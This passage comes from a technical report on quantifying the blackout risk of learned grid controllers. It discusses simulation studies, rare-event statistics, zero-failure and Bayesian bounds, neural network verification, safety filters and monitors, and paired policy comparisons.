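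Human dispatchers also make serious mistakes, but the historical record includes some of them. A new controller's simulated losses include only the failures that the simulation has produced.

Retraining also invalidates the fit, because the new policy may choose different actions in the rare states that matter for the estimate, even if its average performance hardly changes. Failure rates can vary widely between agents. Across five separate driving agents studied by Uesato and colleagues, the expected number of runs before a crash ranged from 200 to 2,700. A tail fitted to pooled losses from before and after an update would describe neither policy.

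After the controller is updated, failures from the old version can help train a failure predictor for the new one, but the utility would have to estimate the probability again from new runs. If the controller keeps learning while in operation, its policy keeps changing, so any estimate would apply only to the version that the analyst saved.

### Better control can lead to heavier loading

All these estimates take the loading of the grid as given, but a good controller may lead a utility to increase it. One reason to want better control is to carry more power over existing lines. If a controller handles overloads well, the utility may connect new customers sooner or postpone a new line, and the extra loading uses up some of the safety margin.

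At 250 MW, the three-line city survives the loss of any one line. Suppose it loses a line ten times a year, and in 1 case out of 5,000 a second line fails before the first is repaired, blacking out the city. That is one blackout every 500 years on average. A learned controller that sheds load quickly prevents half of these blackouts, reducing the rate to one every 1,000 years.

Because of this result, the utility lets demand grow to 300 MW. Losing one line now puts 150 MW on each of the other two, and at least one of them can carry only 130 MW, so the controller has to shed 40 MW after every such fault. If it fails 1 time in 1,000, the city blacks out about once in 100 years, five times as often as before the utility installed the controller. A simulation at 250 MW would have correctly shown the controller halving the risk.

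In this feedback, the utility deliberately raises the loading because the controller performs well, whereas in OPA, preventing small blackouts removes the trigger for upgrades. Both feedbacks could occur on the same grid.

An analyst can allow for the effect by repeating the estimate at several levels of demand. Suppose the controller cuts the rate of large blackouts by three quarters at today's loading, and the rate doubles with every 3% increase in loading. A 6% increase would then cancel the whole benefit. Near the critical loading, the rate could rise faster, so a smaller increase might cancel it.

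Predicting how far loading will rise is harder. It would take a simulation like OPA with the learned controller in its fast loop and a model of how planners respond in its slow loop. The policy would need retraining as the grid changed, so a long simulation would also have to include the training process. None of the studies described here attempts this.

### The nearest existing study

*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining a learned controller with a cascade simulation. It extends Grid2Op to continue a run after customers lose power and to measure the load shed. Each overloaded line trips with a probability that rises with its loading, from 20% at 1.1 times its limit to 100% at 1.5 times. These random trips also provide the fresh randomness that splitting requires.

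At each stage of a cascade, the controller can disconnect one line or do nothing. The researchers cite outage data in which successive stages were typically 10 to 20 minutes apart, which would leave time to decide. They first trained the controller to do nothing, then improved it with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that did well in the Grid2Op benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated cascades with and without the controller on a 14-bus and a 118-bus grid. On the larger grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of stages and line outages, but load shed fell only slightly. The reward explains much of this difference because it gives load shed little weight. Each new line outage subtracts about one point, while load shed subtracts at most one point per stage, even if every customer loses power. Losing half of all demand in one stage therefore lowers the reward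 only about half as much as losing one line. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the small improvement in load shed to this weighting.

Their curves show how often a cascade exceeds a given size after a set of initial outages, which was two to four lines on the 118-bus grid. The yearly frequency of each set of outages isn't given, so the curves can't be converted into λ(x). With 1,000 cascades, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear about once, so the test also provides little information about very large blackouts. Demand came from a single week of records, and the simulator trips only overloaded lines, which leaves out voltage-driven cascades like the Iberian one. The test didn't include a comparison with human dispatchers.

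This study already has much of what an estimate needs: a policy that can be frozen, a simulator that measures load shed, and random events after each stage. An analyst could add yearly frequencies for the initial outages and use splitting with load shed as the level function. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ would take about 32,400 cascades according to the idealised six-stage calculation, or 32 times as many as the test used. Correlated copies and a separate search for harmful actions would both increase this number.

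No study described here estimates the probability, per fault or per year, of a blackout above a stated size under a learned controller, and none estimates the same probability for present operation on the same simulated grid. Both terms of Δλ(x) are therefore missing, even for a test grid.

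## How much operating experience a small probability requires

If no simulation has yet given the rate of large blackouts under a learned controller, a utility could in principle switch the controller on and count them. But on a grid with one large blackout a decade, it would take about a century to reliably detect that the controller had doubled the rate. Most ways of shortening the wait replace operating experience with an assumption, so the conclusion depends on whether that assumption is correct.

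### A record with no failures

Exposure is the operating time, real or simulated, over which someone counts failures. Suppose that blackouts above some size occur independently at a constant yearly rate λ. The chance of seeing none during an exposure of T years is exp(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T years without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

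λ ≤ 3/T

If the true rate of cascading blackouts were above 3/T, the chance of operating for time T without one would be less than 5%. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/T, which would also depend on what the analyst believed before seeing the record.

| Exposure without a failure | Years | Upper limit per year | Return period at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
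| 5 episodes of one week | 0.1 | 31 | 12 days |
| 35 episodes of 28 days | 2.7 | 1.1 | 11 months |
| One grid, same length as the NERC record | 22 | 0.14 | 7 years |
| 20 grids for 10 years each | 200 | 0.015 | 67 years |
| Enough for a 1,000-year return period | 3,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

Tjhay and colleagues' test of bad measurements used 35 episodes of up to 28 days each. A controller with a perfect score in a test of that length could still fail about once a year under the same conditions. Like other benchmark results, this limit doesn't apply to large blackouts on a real grid.

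Two hundred grid-years of real operation would be much more informative. The line fitted to the western record puts blackouts above 30,000 MW at about one every 23 years, so 200 years without one on similar grids would be good evidence that they are less frequent under the controller. But the same line puts blackouts of the whole western grid at one every 110 years. Two hundred years without one of those would only support an upper limit of one every 67 years, which is too weak to show that they are no more frequent under the controller.

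A record with no blackouts also gives no usable estimate of the rate itself. *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) uses the example of someone who has looked at thousands of dogs and never seen one with two tails. The point estimate is zero, and its relative accuracy can't be assessed. Seeing one two-tailed dog would show that the probability isn't zero, but little more. With one blackout in 200 grid-years, the 95% interval for the return period runs from 36 to about 7,900 years.

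### Eleven blackouts for a factor of two

A margin of error of one percentage point is too wide to be useful when the probability is 0.1%. McGrath and Burke (2021) argue in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that the margin for rare events should be relative to the probability. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed to Estimate Event Probability?*, give a rule of this kind for blackouts. Estimating the probability of a rare event within a factor of 2, with 95% confidence, takes 11 occurrences.

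The Poisson distribution leads to the same number. With 11 events the relative error is about 30%, but at such low counts the uncertainty is lopsided, so an exact interval is better than adding and subtracting two standard errors:

| Events observed | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.21 to 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.32 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 11 | 0.50 to 1.8 |
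| 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

The lower end of the interval is slightly more than a factor of 2 below the estimate with 10 events, and almost exactly a factor of 2 below it with 11. The table doesn't include the length of the record because only the number of events matters. At the fitted western rates, collecting 11 blackouts above 10,000 MW would take about 85 years, and collecting 11 above 30,000 MW would take about 250 years. A crude Monte Carlo study of an event with probability 10⁻⁶ would need about 11 million runs to produce 11 events.

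Tindemans and Strbac (2013) point out in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* that the rule covers only a yes-or-no outcome. The heavy tail makes the average load shed harder to estimate. Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate error bars, only redraws values already in the sample, so it can't allow for a huge blackout that hasn't happened yet.

Their alternative sorts the observed losses and assigns a random share of the probability to each gap between neighbouring values, including the gap between the largest observed loss and the largest possible one. It makes no assumption about where in the gap that probability lies. In a simple version, this amounts to adding one unseen observation that could have any value. For n days with a total loss of S on a grid that can lose at most M, the expected daily loss is then between

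S/(n + 1) and (S + M)/(n + 1)

After 1,000 days without any load shed on a 150,000 MW grid, the expected loss is between 0 and 150 MW a day. Bootstrapping those days would give an estimate of exactly zero. The record doesn't rule out the upper figure, which assumes that the whole grid could black out about once in 1,000 days. That assumption is extremely pessimistic, but an analyst would need other evidence to justify a lower figure.

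### A century to detect a doubling

T&D World, a trade magazine, puts wide-area blackouts at about one every ten years. Suppose this is the known rate under present operation and a learned controller might have doubled it. The utility wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance) and at least an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (80% power).

Over 100 years it expects 10 blackouts if nothing has changed and 20 if the rate has doubled. Say it raises the alarm at 16 or more. The chance of a false alarm is then 4.9%, and the chance of catching a doubling is 84%. The shortest exposure that meets both requirements is about 91 years, with an alarm at 15 blackouts. Larger changes show up much sooner:

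| True rate with the controller | Grid-years needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | about 300 |
| 2 times | 91 |
| 3 times | 30 |
| 5 times | 11 |
| 10 times | 3 |

A few years of operation would therefore be enough to identify a terrible controller, but one only twice as dangerous as the dispatchers could run for decades without anyone being able to prove it.

These figures are optimistic because they take the old rate as known. If the utility has to estimate that rate from a record of equal length, it needs about 180 years of each kind of operation. The old rate may also have changed over time. Carreras and colleagues fitted a drifting rate to the gaps between blackouts reported from 1984 to 2006. It ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 a day in the West, a factor of more than 2, and from 0.016 to 0.13 a day in the East, a factor of about 8. These changes occurred without a learned controller,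 so a doubling after a utility installed one could easily have another cause.

Counting smaller blackouts gives an answer sooner. The western grid has about 1.2 blackouts above 1,000 MW a year, so a doubling of that rate would be detectable in seven or eight years. But this is little evidence about the largest blackouts unless the controller keeps the tail of the size distribution the same shape, and in the OPA experiment on better operators, the frequencies of small and large blackouts changed in opposite directions.

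A large improvement is somewhat easier to show. T&D World suggests a goal of one wide-area blackout in 100 years. A controller that met this goal would have a 74% chance of going 30 years without a blackout, which would be long enough to reject the old rate of one a decade. Showing that the controller had met the goal would take 300 years without a blackout.

### The argument that testing cannot reach very low rates

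Software engineers faced this problem before grid operators did. In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not establish the failure rates that regulators wanted for aircraft and other critical systems. One was Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, so that its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. In a life test, engineers run n copies under real operating conditions until they have seen r failures, which takes on average

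(average time to failure) × r/n

The first failure takes over a million years to occur with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Stopping after one failure also leaves a high risk of reaching the wrong conclusion.

The method remains impractical even when programmers fix bugs during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs, in which failures became rarer as programmers removed bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

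*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, leaving the rare ones. By the 40th failure of one command-and-control system, engineers had tested it for 22 times the average time to failure estimated at that point. By the 130th, they had tested it for 70 times the estimate. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

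A utility could also use redundancy, training three controllers separately and acting only when two agree. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the voted system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ an hour. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. There is at least as much reason to expect shared flaws in three networks trained on the same simulator and demand records.

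The argument that testing can't establish a low enough failure rate is weaker for a grid controller than for flight software, because the acceptable rate is much higher. One blackout a decade is about 10⁻⁵ an hour, and one in 1,000 years is about 10⁻⁷. Butler and Finelli class rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ as moderate reliability, where measurement is at least conceivable. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions whether even avionics software needs extremely low failure rates, given that testing can't produce a low enough bound.

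The other difference is speed. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and a controller that acts every five minutes is slow in this sense. At 0.1 seconds per simulated decision, simulating a year of operation takes about three hours. The 3,000 clean years needed for a 1,000-year limit would take a year on one processor, or four days on a hundred.

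But those years are simulated, so the guarantee applies only to the simulator. Real operating experience is scarce because there are very few large grids, whereas an airline can accumulate experience on hundreds of identical planes. If ten large grids ran the same controller and the true rate were one blackout per grid every 100 years, collecting 11 blackouts would take 110 years on average.

### What prior evidence can add

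The bounds so far use only the test record as evidence. In practice an engineer knows other things about a controller, and Bayesian statistics can include them. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes the system's actual failure probability, which generally nobody will know, from the probability that an assessor can justify on the available evidence. Bayesian methods calculate this second probability by starting with a prior (a distribution of belief about the failure rate) and updating it as the record grows.

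A vague prior adds nothing to the evidence from operating experience. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees T years without failure, the chance of another t years without failure is T/(T + t). After 2.7 years without failure, the chance of another 2.7 years without failure is therefore only 50%.

A detailed prior would help more, but few people could defend its exact shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a probability θ that the rate is no higher than an ambitious target λ₁. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement to calculate how confident to be, after T years without a failure, that the rate is no higher than a weaker limit λ₂.

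The most pessimistic prior puts the whole of θ exactly at λ₁ and the rest just above λ₂, because a system just over the limit is the kind most likely to produce a misleading clean record. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence ≥ θ exp(−λ₁T) / [θ exp(−λ₁T) + (1 − θ) exp(−λ₂T)]

and the exposure needed for 95% confidence is

T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (λ₂ − λ₁)

for any θ below 95%. Suppose the target is one large blackout in 100 years and the limit is one in 10:

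| Prior probability that the controller meets the target (θ) | Clean years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 |
| 50% | 33 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 8 |

The ordinary zero-failure bound needs 30 years for the same limit. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore saves time only when the assessor is already fairly confident, and a sceptic needs more experience than the ordinary bound requires. The method partly answers the 1993 papers by showing that modest testing can turn strong prior confidence into very strong confidence, but the assessor still has to get that prior confidence from somewhere else.

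The method is easiest to justify for simple software that engineers have good reason to think contains no faults, in which case λ₁ is zero. How far anyone can trust such a judgement is itself a research question, which *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) addresses. It is difficult to see how an engineer could make that judgement about a controller that is a neural network with thousands of inputs. A grid will also have some large blackouts whatever controls it, so a rate of zero could only refer to blackouts that the controller causes, and investigators would have to be able to tell those apart from the rest.

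An assessor could base θ on long simulations, but would then have to account for the chance that the simulator is wrong. If there is a 20% chance that it leaves out something important, as a DC model leaves out voltage, a perfect result in that simulator can't by itself justify a θ much above 80%.

Under this method, a single blackout reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. If the assessor has specified only θ, the most pessimistic prior after a blackout places all of the probability θ at a rate of exactly zero, which the blackout has ruled out. To draw any useful conclusion, the assessor then has to specify more of the prior.

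### Why experience does not simply add up

The example of 200 grid-years assumed that twenty grids could run the same controller for a decade and pool their records. Retraining is probably the most serious obstacle to this. A retrained policy is in effect a new controller, so strictly speaking its exposure starts again from zero. If the twenty utilities retrain once a year, each version accumulates only 20 grid-years, and a record with no cascading blackouts puts an upper limit of 0.15 a year on its blackout rate. If they retrain every three months, the limit rises to 0.6 a year.

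The new version usually resembles the old one, so the earlier experience is probably still relevant, but retraining may have introduced a flaw. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad bug fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Suppose each retraining has a 1 in 50 chance of introducing a flaw that causes one large blackout a year. This adds 0.02 a year to the expected rate just after an update, which is more than the limit of 0.015 from 200 clean grid-years. To count the earlier experience, a utility would need evidence that bad retrainings are much rarer than 1 in 50.

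Freezing the policy avoids this, but distribution shift then grows as the grid changes around it.

Grids also differ from each other. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to measure how stressful a site is well enough to predict one site's reliability from another's. A limit calculated from pooled records therefore applies only to the average across grids. If twenty grids each run for ten years without a blackout, the average rate could still be 0.015 blackouts a year per grid. That average could come from one grid with a rate of 0.3 a year and nineteen with a rate of zero, because the only evidence about that one grid is its own ten years.

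A 10,000 MW grid can't have a 30,000 MW blackout, so its clean record is not direct evidence about events of that size. Utilities that share a synchronous grid also share its largest blackouts, so if ten utilities in the western grid each run the controller for a year, they collect ten utility-years of local experience but only one year of evidence about a collapse of the whole western grid.

Twenty grids running the same model don't provide twenty independent tests of it. Suppose the model has a flaw that appears only in an extreme heatwave, which hits the whole region once in 20 years on average. Twenty neighbouring grids accumulate 200 grid-years in a decade, but they have only a 39% chance of experiencing even one such heatwave, the same as a single grid. Two hundred independent grid-years would include about ten.

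Near misses look like an attractive substitute, since there are so many more of them. Let M be the number of near misses in T years, for instance occasions when a line stayed overloaded for ten minutes. If none led to a large blackout, the 95% limit on the probability that a near miss becomes one is 3/M. Multiplying by the yearly rate of near misses gives

(M/T) × (3/M) = 3/T

Counting near misses helps only if the probability that one becomes a blackout is known from another source, such as simulation or years of operation by dispatchers. If that probability has to come from the same operating record, the number of near misses cancels out of the estimate and the limit is the same as before. A controller can also change both the number of near misses and the probability that one becomes a blackout. If it clears ordinary overloads quickly, it will have fewer near misses, but the remaining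 ones may be those it can't handle.

### What outage reports record

Pooling also requires reports that record whether a learned controller was involved. LaCommare (2013) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory explains that American bulk power disturbance reports are meant to alert industry and first responders to an emergency while it is happening, and were not designed for reliability research. The main reporting thresholds that Carreras and colleagues list, from the Department of Energy's form EIA-417 (now DOE-417), concern megawatts, customers and emergency load shedding, and none depends on what software was running. It isn't clear that either the current form or NERC's event analysis, which looks into causes afterwards, would reliably record a learned controller's part in an outage.

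RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. That rule would fill much of the gap, but advisory tools would still be hard to account for. In the arrangement Tjhay and colleagues describe, software recommends an action and a dispatcher accepts it, asks for more information or looks for a different action. If an accepted recommendation starts a cascade, the report could reasonably list operator action as the cause.

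The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what an analyst would need. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, and Article 73 requires their providers to report serious incidents once they have found a causal link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. Serious incidents include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout may not count as irreversible, since operators usually restore power within hours or days. A controller that relieves overloads may also not count as a safety component.

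The duty also does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 15 of the Act also requires robustness, but Tjhay and colleagues note that the article provides no method for measuring it.

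Even a complete list of blackouts involving learned controllers isn't enough to calculate a rate. The calculation also requires exposure data, including how many hours each version ran, on which grid, with which permitted actions, and whether a person approved its decisions. Three blackouts in ten grid-years would be alarming, while three in 1,000 grid-years would be better than the present record. A reader who has only incident reports, filed after something goes wrong, can't tell which rate is correct.

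## Proofs, safety layers, comparisons and expert judgement

Counting blackouts takes too long to show whether a learned controller is safe, but other evidence is available sooner. Engineers can prove limits on a neural network's outputs, put a fixed check between the controller and the grid, compare the controller with present practice in simulation, or ask experts. The comparison is the most useful for estimating risk because it gives a ratio that a utility can multiply by the historical blackout rate. Proofs and safety layers can rule out particular errors, but they don't yet put an upper limit on the probability of a cascade.

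### Proving a bound on a network's outputs

Testing a neural network on 5,000 grid states does not show what it does in other states. Verification looks for the network's worst output across all inputs in a stated range.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that predict the cheapest way to run a grid within its limits. The usual optimisation software is slow. A trained network produces an answer almost immediately, but that answer may break a limit.

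The exact method turns the search into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most neurons in these networks output h = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If z always lies between L (negative) and U (positive), four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U × b, h ≤ z − L × (1 − b)

Here b is either 1, which forces h = z, or 0, which forces h = 0. A solver then searches the permitted inputs for the largest violation of a limit. But each neuron adds a yes-or-no choice, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The AC power flow equations make the problem even harder.

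Bound propagation is much faster. It replaces each neuron's bent curve with a straight line above it and another below it, then carries these lines through the network to get limits on the output. The limits are always valid but may be loose. For example, take a tiny network with the output

y = x − 2 × max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

The true maximum is 1, at x = 1. If the lower line for the bent term is zero, the bound becomes y ≤ x, which allows values up to 2 and so can't prove that y stays within a safety limit of 1.5. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives the proof, because y equals x on the left half and 2 − x on the right, and neither exceeds 1. Verification software automates this splitting and stops when it has a proof, finds a real violation or runs out of time.

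Giraud and colleagues used bound propagation twice. During training, they penalised the network for its worst possible violation as well as for its errors on examples. Afterwards, they used the slower splitting method to search for the smallest violation they could prove the network never exceeds. These are their results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. A violation of 0.1 means a voltage is outside its limit by 10% of the normal value.

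| Grid | Worst voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proved bound | Proved bound without the training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 buses | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 buses | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 buses | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

The training penalty greatly improved the bounds with little loss of accuracy. On the 57-bus grid, it also allowed a proof that no line would exceed its limit. But the researchers accept that a bound of 0.35 is still too weak for operation. On a 400-kilovolt grid, it would allow a voltage 140 kilovolts outside the limit. The true worst case lies between the test result and the bound, and the computing time limit of 100 to 300 seconds probably explains part of the gap.

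The bounds also apply to the network's predicted voltages, which may differ from those on the real grid. On the 793-bus grid, the demand implied by the predictions at individual buses differed from the actual demand by about 15% on average, and by 28% for reactive power. A second type of network avoids this by predicting only generator settings and having a conventional power flow solver compute the rest. But current methods can't carry bounds through that solver, so the proofs for this type cover generators but not line flows.

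### Why a bound on one decision is not a bound on a cascade

Even if a future learned controller came with a proof that its decisions never break a limit, the grid could still black out, because the proof would cover the state just after each decision but not the next fault. In the three-line city at 250 MW, a controller that did nothing after the first outage would have broken no limit, yet the second outage cut off the whole city.

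Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that each decision an autonomous system makes changes which later actions are possible. The limits therefore have to hold over the whole sequence of decisions. Giraud and colleagues leave to future work even the simplest limits of this kind, such as how fast a generator can change its output.

Their proofs also assume that the set of lines is fixed and that demand stays between 60% and 100% of its nominal level. The first outage in a cascade takes the grid outside these conditions. An engineer could repeat the proof for other sets of lines, but the 118-bus grid in the Grid2Op benchmark has 186 lines, and three of them can fail in about 6.3 million sequences. Checking every sequence at 100 seconds each would take 20 years on one processor, even ignoring differences in timing and longer cascades.

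Staying within steady-state limits also doesn't guarantee that the grid will settle after a disturbance. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2025) trains networks to produce stability functions, which are mathematical tests of whether it will. The method searches for cases where the test gives a wrong answer, adds them to the training data and repeats. Earlier learned functions became invalid whenever the grid's layout changed, as it does with every line outage. The new method is designed to work across layouts, but its verification step may cover only new operating conditions. New layouts would then be checked separately on a large sample, which can provide good evidence but not a proof.

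### What an N-1 filter changed

A safety layer checks each action before it reaches the grid. Malik's layer simulates the proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. This stops a controller from creating an overload, but it can also block a useful emergency action. For example, if a line is at 130% of its limit and the best action would bring it down to 99%, the layer blocks that action and leaves the line at 130%.

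An N-1 filter looks one fault further ahead. Hassouna and colleagues added one to their imitation controller, which works as follows:

1. Take the controller's ten highest-ranked actions.
2. Simulate each action with all lines in service, and again with each line out in turn.
3. Choose the action whose worst outage leaves the busiest line least loaded.
4. If every action leaves some line overloaded after some outage, ignore the outages and choose the action that works best without them.

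With 186 lines, this takes almost 1,900 power flow calculations per decision. Because of step 4, the filter favors actions that pass the N-1 test but does not guarantee that the controller takes one. The controller is most likely to take an action that fails the test when the grid is heavily stressed, which is when the next outage is most dangerous.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
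|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 43.84 | 44.43 |
| Median score | 43.96 | 43.49 |
| Median survival | 1,293 steps | 1,299 steps |
| Median survival, calculated per scenario first | 1,479 steps | 1,566 steps |

The last row shows a gain of 6%, or about seven hours of simulated operation. The other measures barely changed, and the median score fell. The standard deviation of the scores across the 20 random seeds was more than 3 points, so the difference of 0.59 in the mean has a standard error of about 1.1 if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. Hassouna and colleagues tested the filtered controller against four others and found significant improvements, but they report no test against the same controller without the filter. These results are weak evidence that the filter helped.

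Another option is to remove risky actions from the controller's choices in advance. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) limits its controllers to layouts in which losing any one line does not automatically cause a blackout. This restriction needs no calculation during operation, but it concerns only how the grid is connected, so an outage could still overload the remaining lines.

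### Two channels and a shared sensor

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of a controller and its safety layer. Suppose the controller proposes one dangerous action a year and the layer misses 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, dangerous actions reach the grid at a rate of

1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

or once a century. Now suppose that in 5% of cases, a faulty sensor both causes the dangerous action and makes it look safe to the layer. The rate is then at least 0.05 a year, or once every 20 years. Adding the layer's ordinary misses brings it to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. A layer that missed only 1 in 10,000 would still let through 0.05 a year, so it would be much better to give the layer its own sensors.

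Failures can also coincide without shared equipment, because some situations are difficult for both channels. Suppose the layer misses 10% of dangerous actions in the hardest tenth of grid states and none elsewhere. In a test spread evenly over all states, it misses 1%. But if the controller makes 80% of its dangerous proposals in those hard states, the layer misses 8% of them, and the rate is 0.08 a year.

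*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way around this problem for one kind of design. The approach grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where a protection system with about 100,000 lines of software has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Someone might plausibly claim that the backup was free of faults, though nobody could plausibly claim this about the software.

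Their argument replaces the backup's failure rate with the probability that it has any relevant fault at all. The whole system can fail only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which doesn't vary from one situation to the next. So if both probabilities are known, a failure of the main channel doesn't make an imperfect backup any more likely, and multiplying them is valid. For a controller with a monitor that watches it continuously, the result is

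rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

where F is the controller's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything they share, such as sensors. With F = 1 a year, P = 0.01 and M = 0.05 a year, the limit is 0.06 a year.

This resembles the earlier answer, but the 0.01 has a different meaning. It is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the monitor catches every dangerous action outside M, and a 1% chance that it has a fault. The formula uses the pessimistic assumption that a faulty monitor catches none, so one dangerous action a year gets through. A utility that has installed the monitor doesn't know which case it is in.

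Littlewood and Rushby think a very simple, formally verified monitor can achieve a P of around 1 in 1,000. A rule against switching actions that would cut off a substation might qualify, because a short program can check it. An N-1 filter is a harder case because it depends on a power flow solver, a forecast and an accurate model of the grid. A second neural network that screens actions, like the one Dogoulis and Cordy trained, would not qualify.

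The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still be linked. If a controller fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the grid needs, the assessor should probably also trust the designers' monitor less. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) continues this work with a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

Even a perfect monitor protects only against what it checks. A flawless check on line loading would not have detected the voltage rise in Spain. A monitor can also be wrong about what counts as a fault. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as bad data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to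 recover.

A grid could have the same problem, because a plausibility check that discards extreme measurements would catch many sensor faults and crude attacks but might also discard correct measurements during a cascade. The risk calculation therefore has to include the harm from false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends the decision to a dispatcher with ten minutes to spare, but one that blocks load shedding in the last few seconds before a collapse could do as much harm as the failure the check was meant to prevent.

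### Comparing two policies on the same disturbances

Instead of estimating each blackout rate separately, an analyst can run the controller and a model of present practice through the same simulated storms, faults and demand. Suppose that in 100,000 simulated disturbances, present practice ends in a large blackout 100 times and the controller 80 times, a ratio of 0.8. The precision of this ratio depends on how often they fail together. If both fail in a cases, only present practice in b and only the controller in c, the relative error is given approximately by

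(relative error)² = (b + c) / [(a + b) × (a + c)]

| Both fail (a) | Only present practice fails (b) | Only the controller fails (c) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 0.60 to 1.07 |

In the top row, the controller is clearly better. Running the two on different disturbances would give an interval like the one in the bottom row, and matching the top row would then take 4.5 times as many disturbances. Pairing helps when some storms cause blackouts under almost any operator, because those storms count equally against both. It gives no advantage if the controller fails only in cases the other operator would handle, for instance through bad switching on quiet days.

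The simulation has to keep the disturbances the same across the runs being compared. If it draws all its random numbers from one sequence, a single extra draw after a controller's action can change every later storm. Giving each line and each weather event its own sequence prevents this.

Hassouna and colleagues tested their controllers on the same scenarios with the same 20 seeds, so they could have used a paired analysis. They instead used Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. If the scores with and without the N-1 filter had a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, pairing would have cut the standard error of the difference from 1.1 to about 0.35. The gain of 0.59 would still have been only 1.7 standard errors, slightly too small to be statistically significant.

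Some errors in the simulator also cancel in the ratio. If it produces twice as many storms as the real climate, both failure rates double and the ratio stays the same, although the difference between the rates doubles. Errors in relay behaviour also cancel if both policies fail through the same chain of events. In the earlier example, a small error in the chance that an overloaded line trips made the estimate 1.8 times too low for blackouts that need two such trips. If every blackout under both policies needs two, that factor cancels. If the controller's blackouts come from its own switching and need no such trips, only the estimate for present practice is too low. A simulated ratio of 0.8 then corresponds to a true ratio of about 0.45, so the simulation understates the controller's advantage.

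An omitted mechanism can bias the result the other way. Suppose a simulation that does not model voltage produces 10 large blackouts per 1,000 years under present practice and 8 under the controller, a ratio of 0.80. If voltage collapses would add 2 to each, the ratio rises only to 0.83. If they would add 2 under present practice but 6 under the controller, because it never learned to manage voltage, the ratio rises to 1.17 and the controller is more dangerous than present practice.

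A trustworthy ratio would be very useful because the historical record supplies the other half of the calculation:

Δλ(x) = (ratio − 1) × λ(x) under present operation

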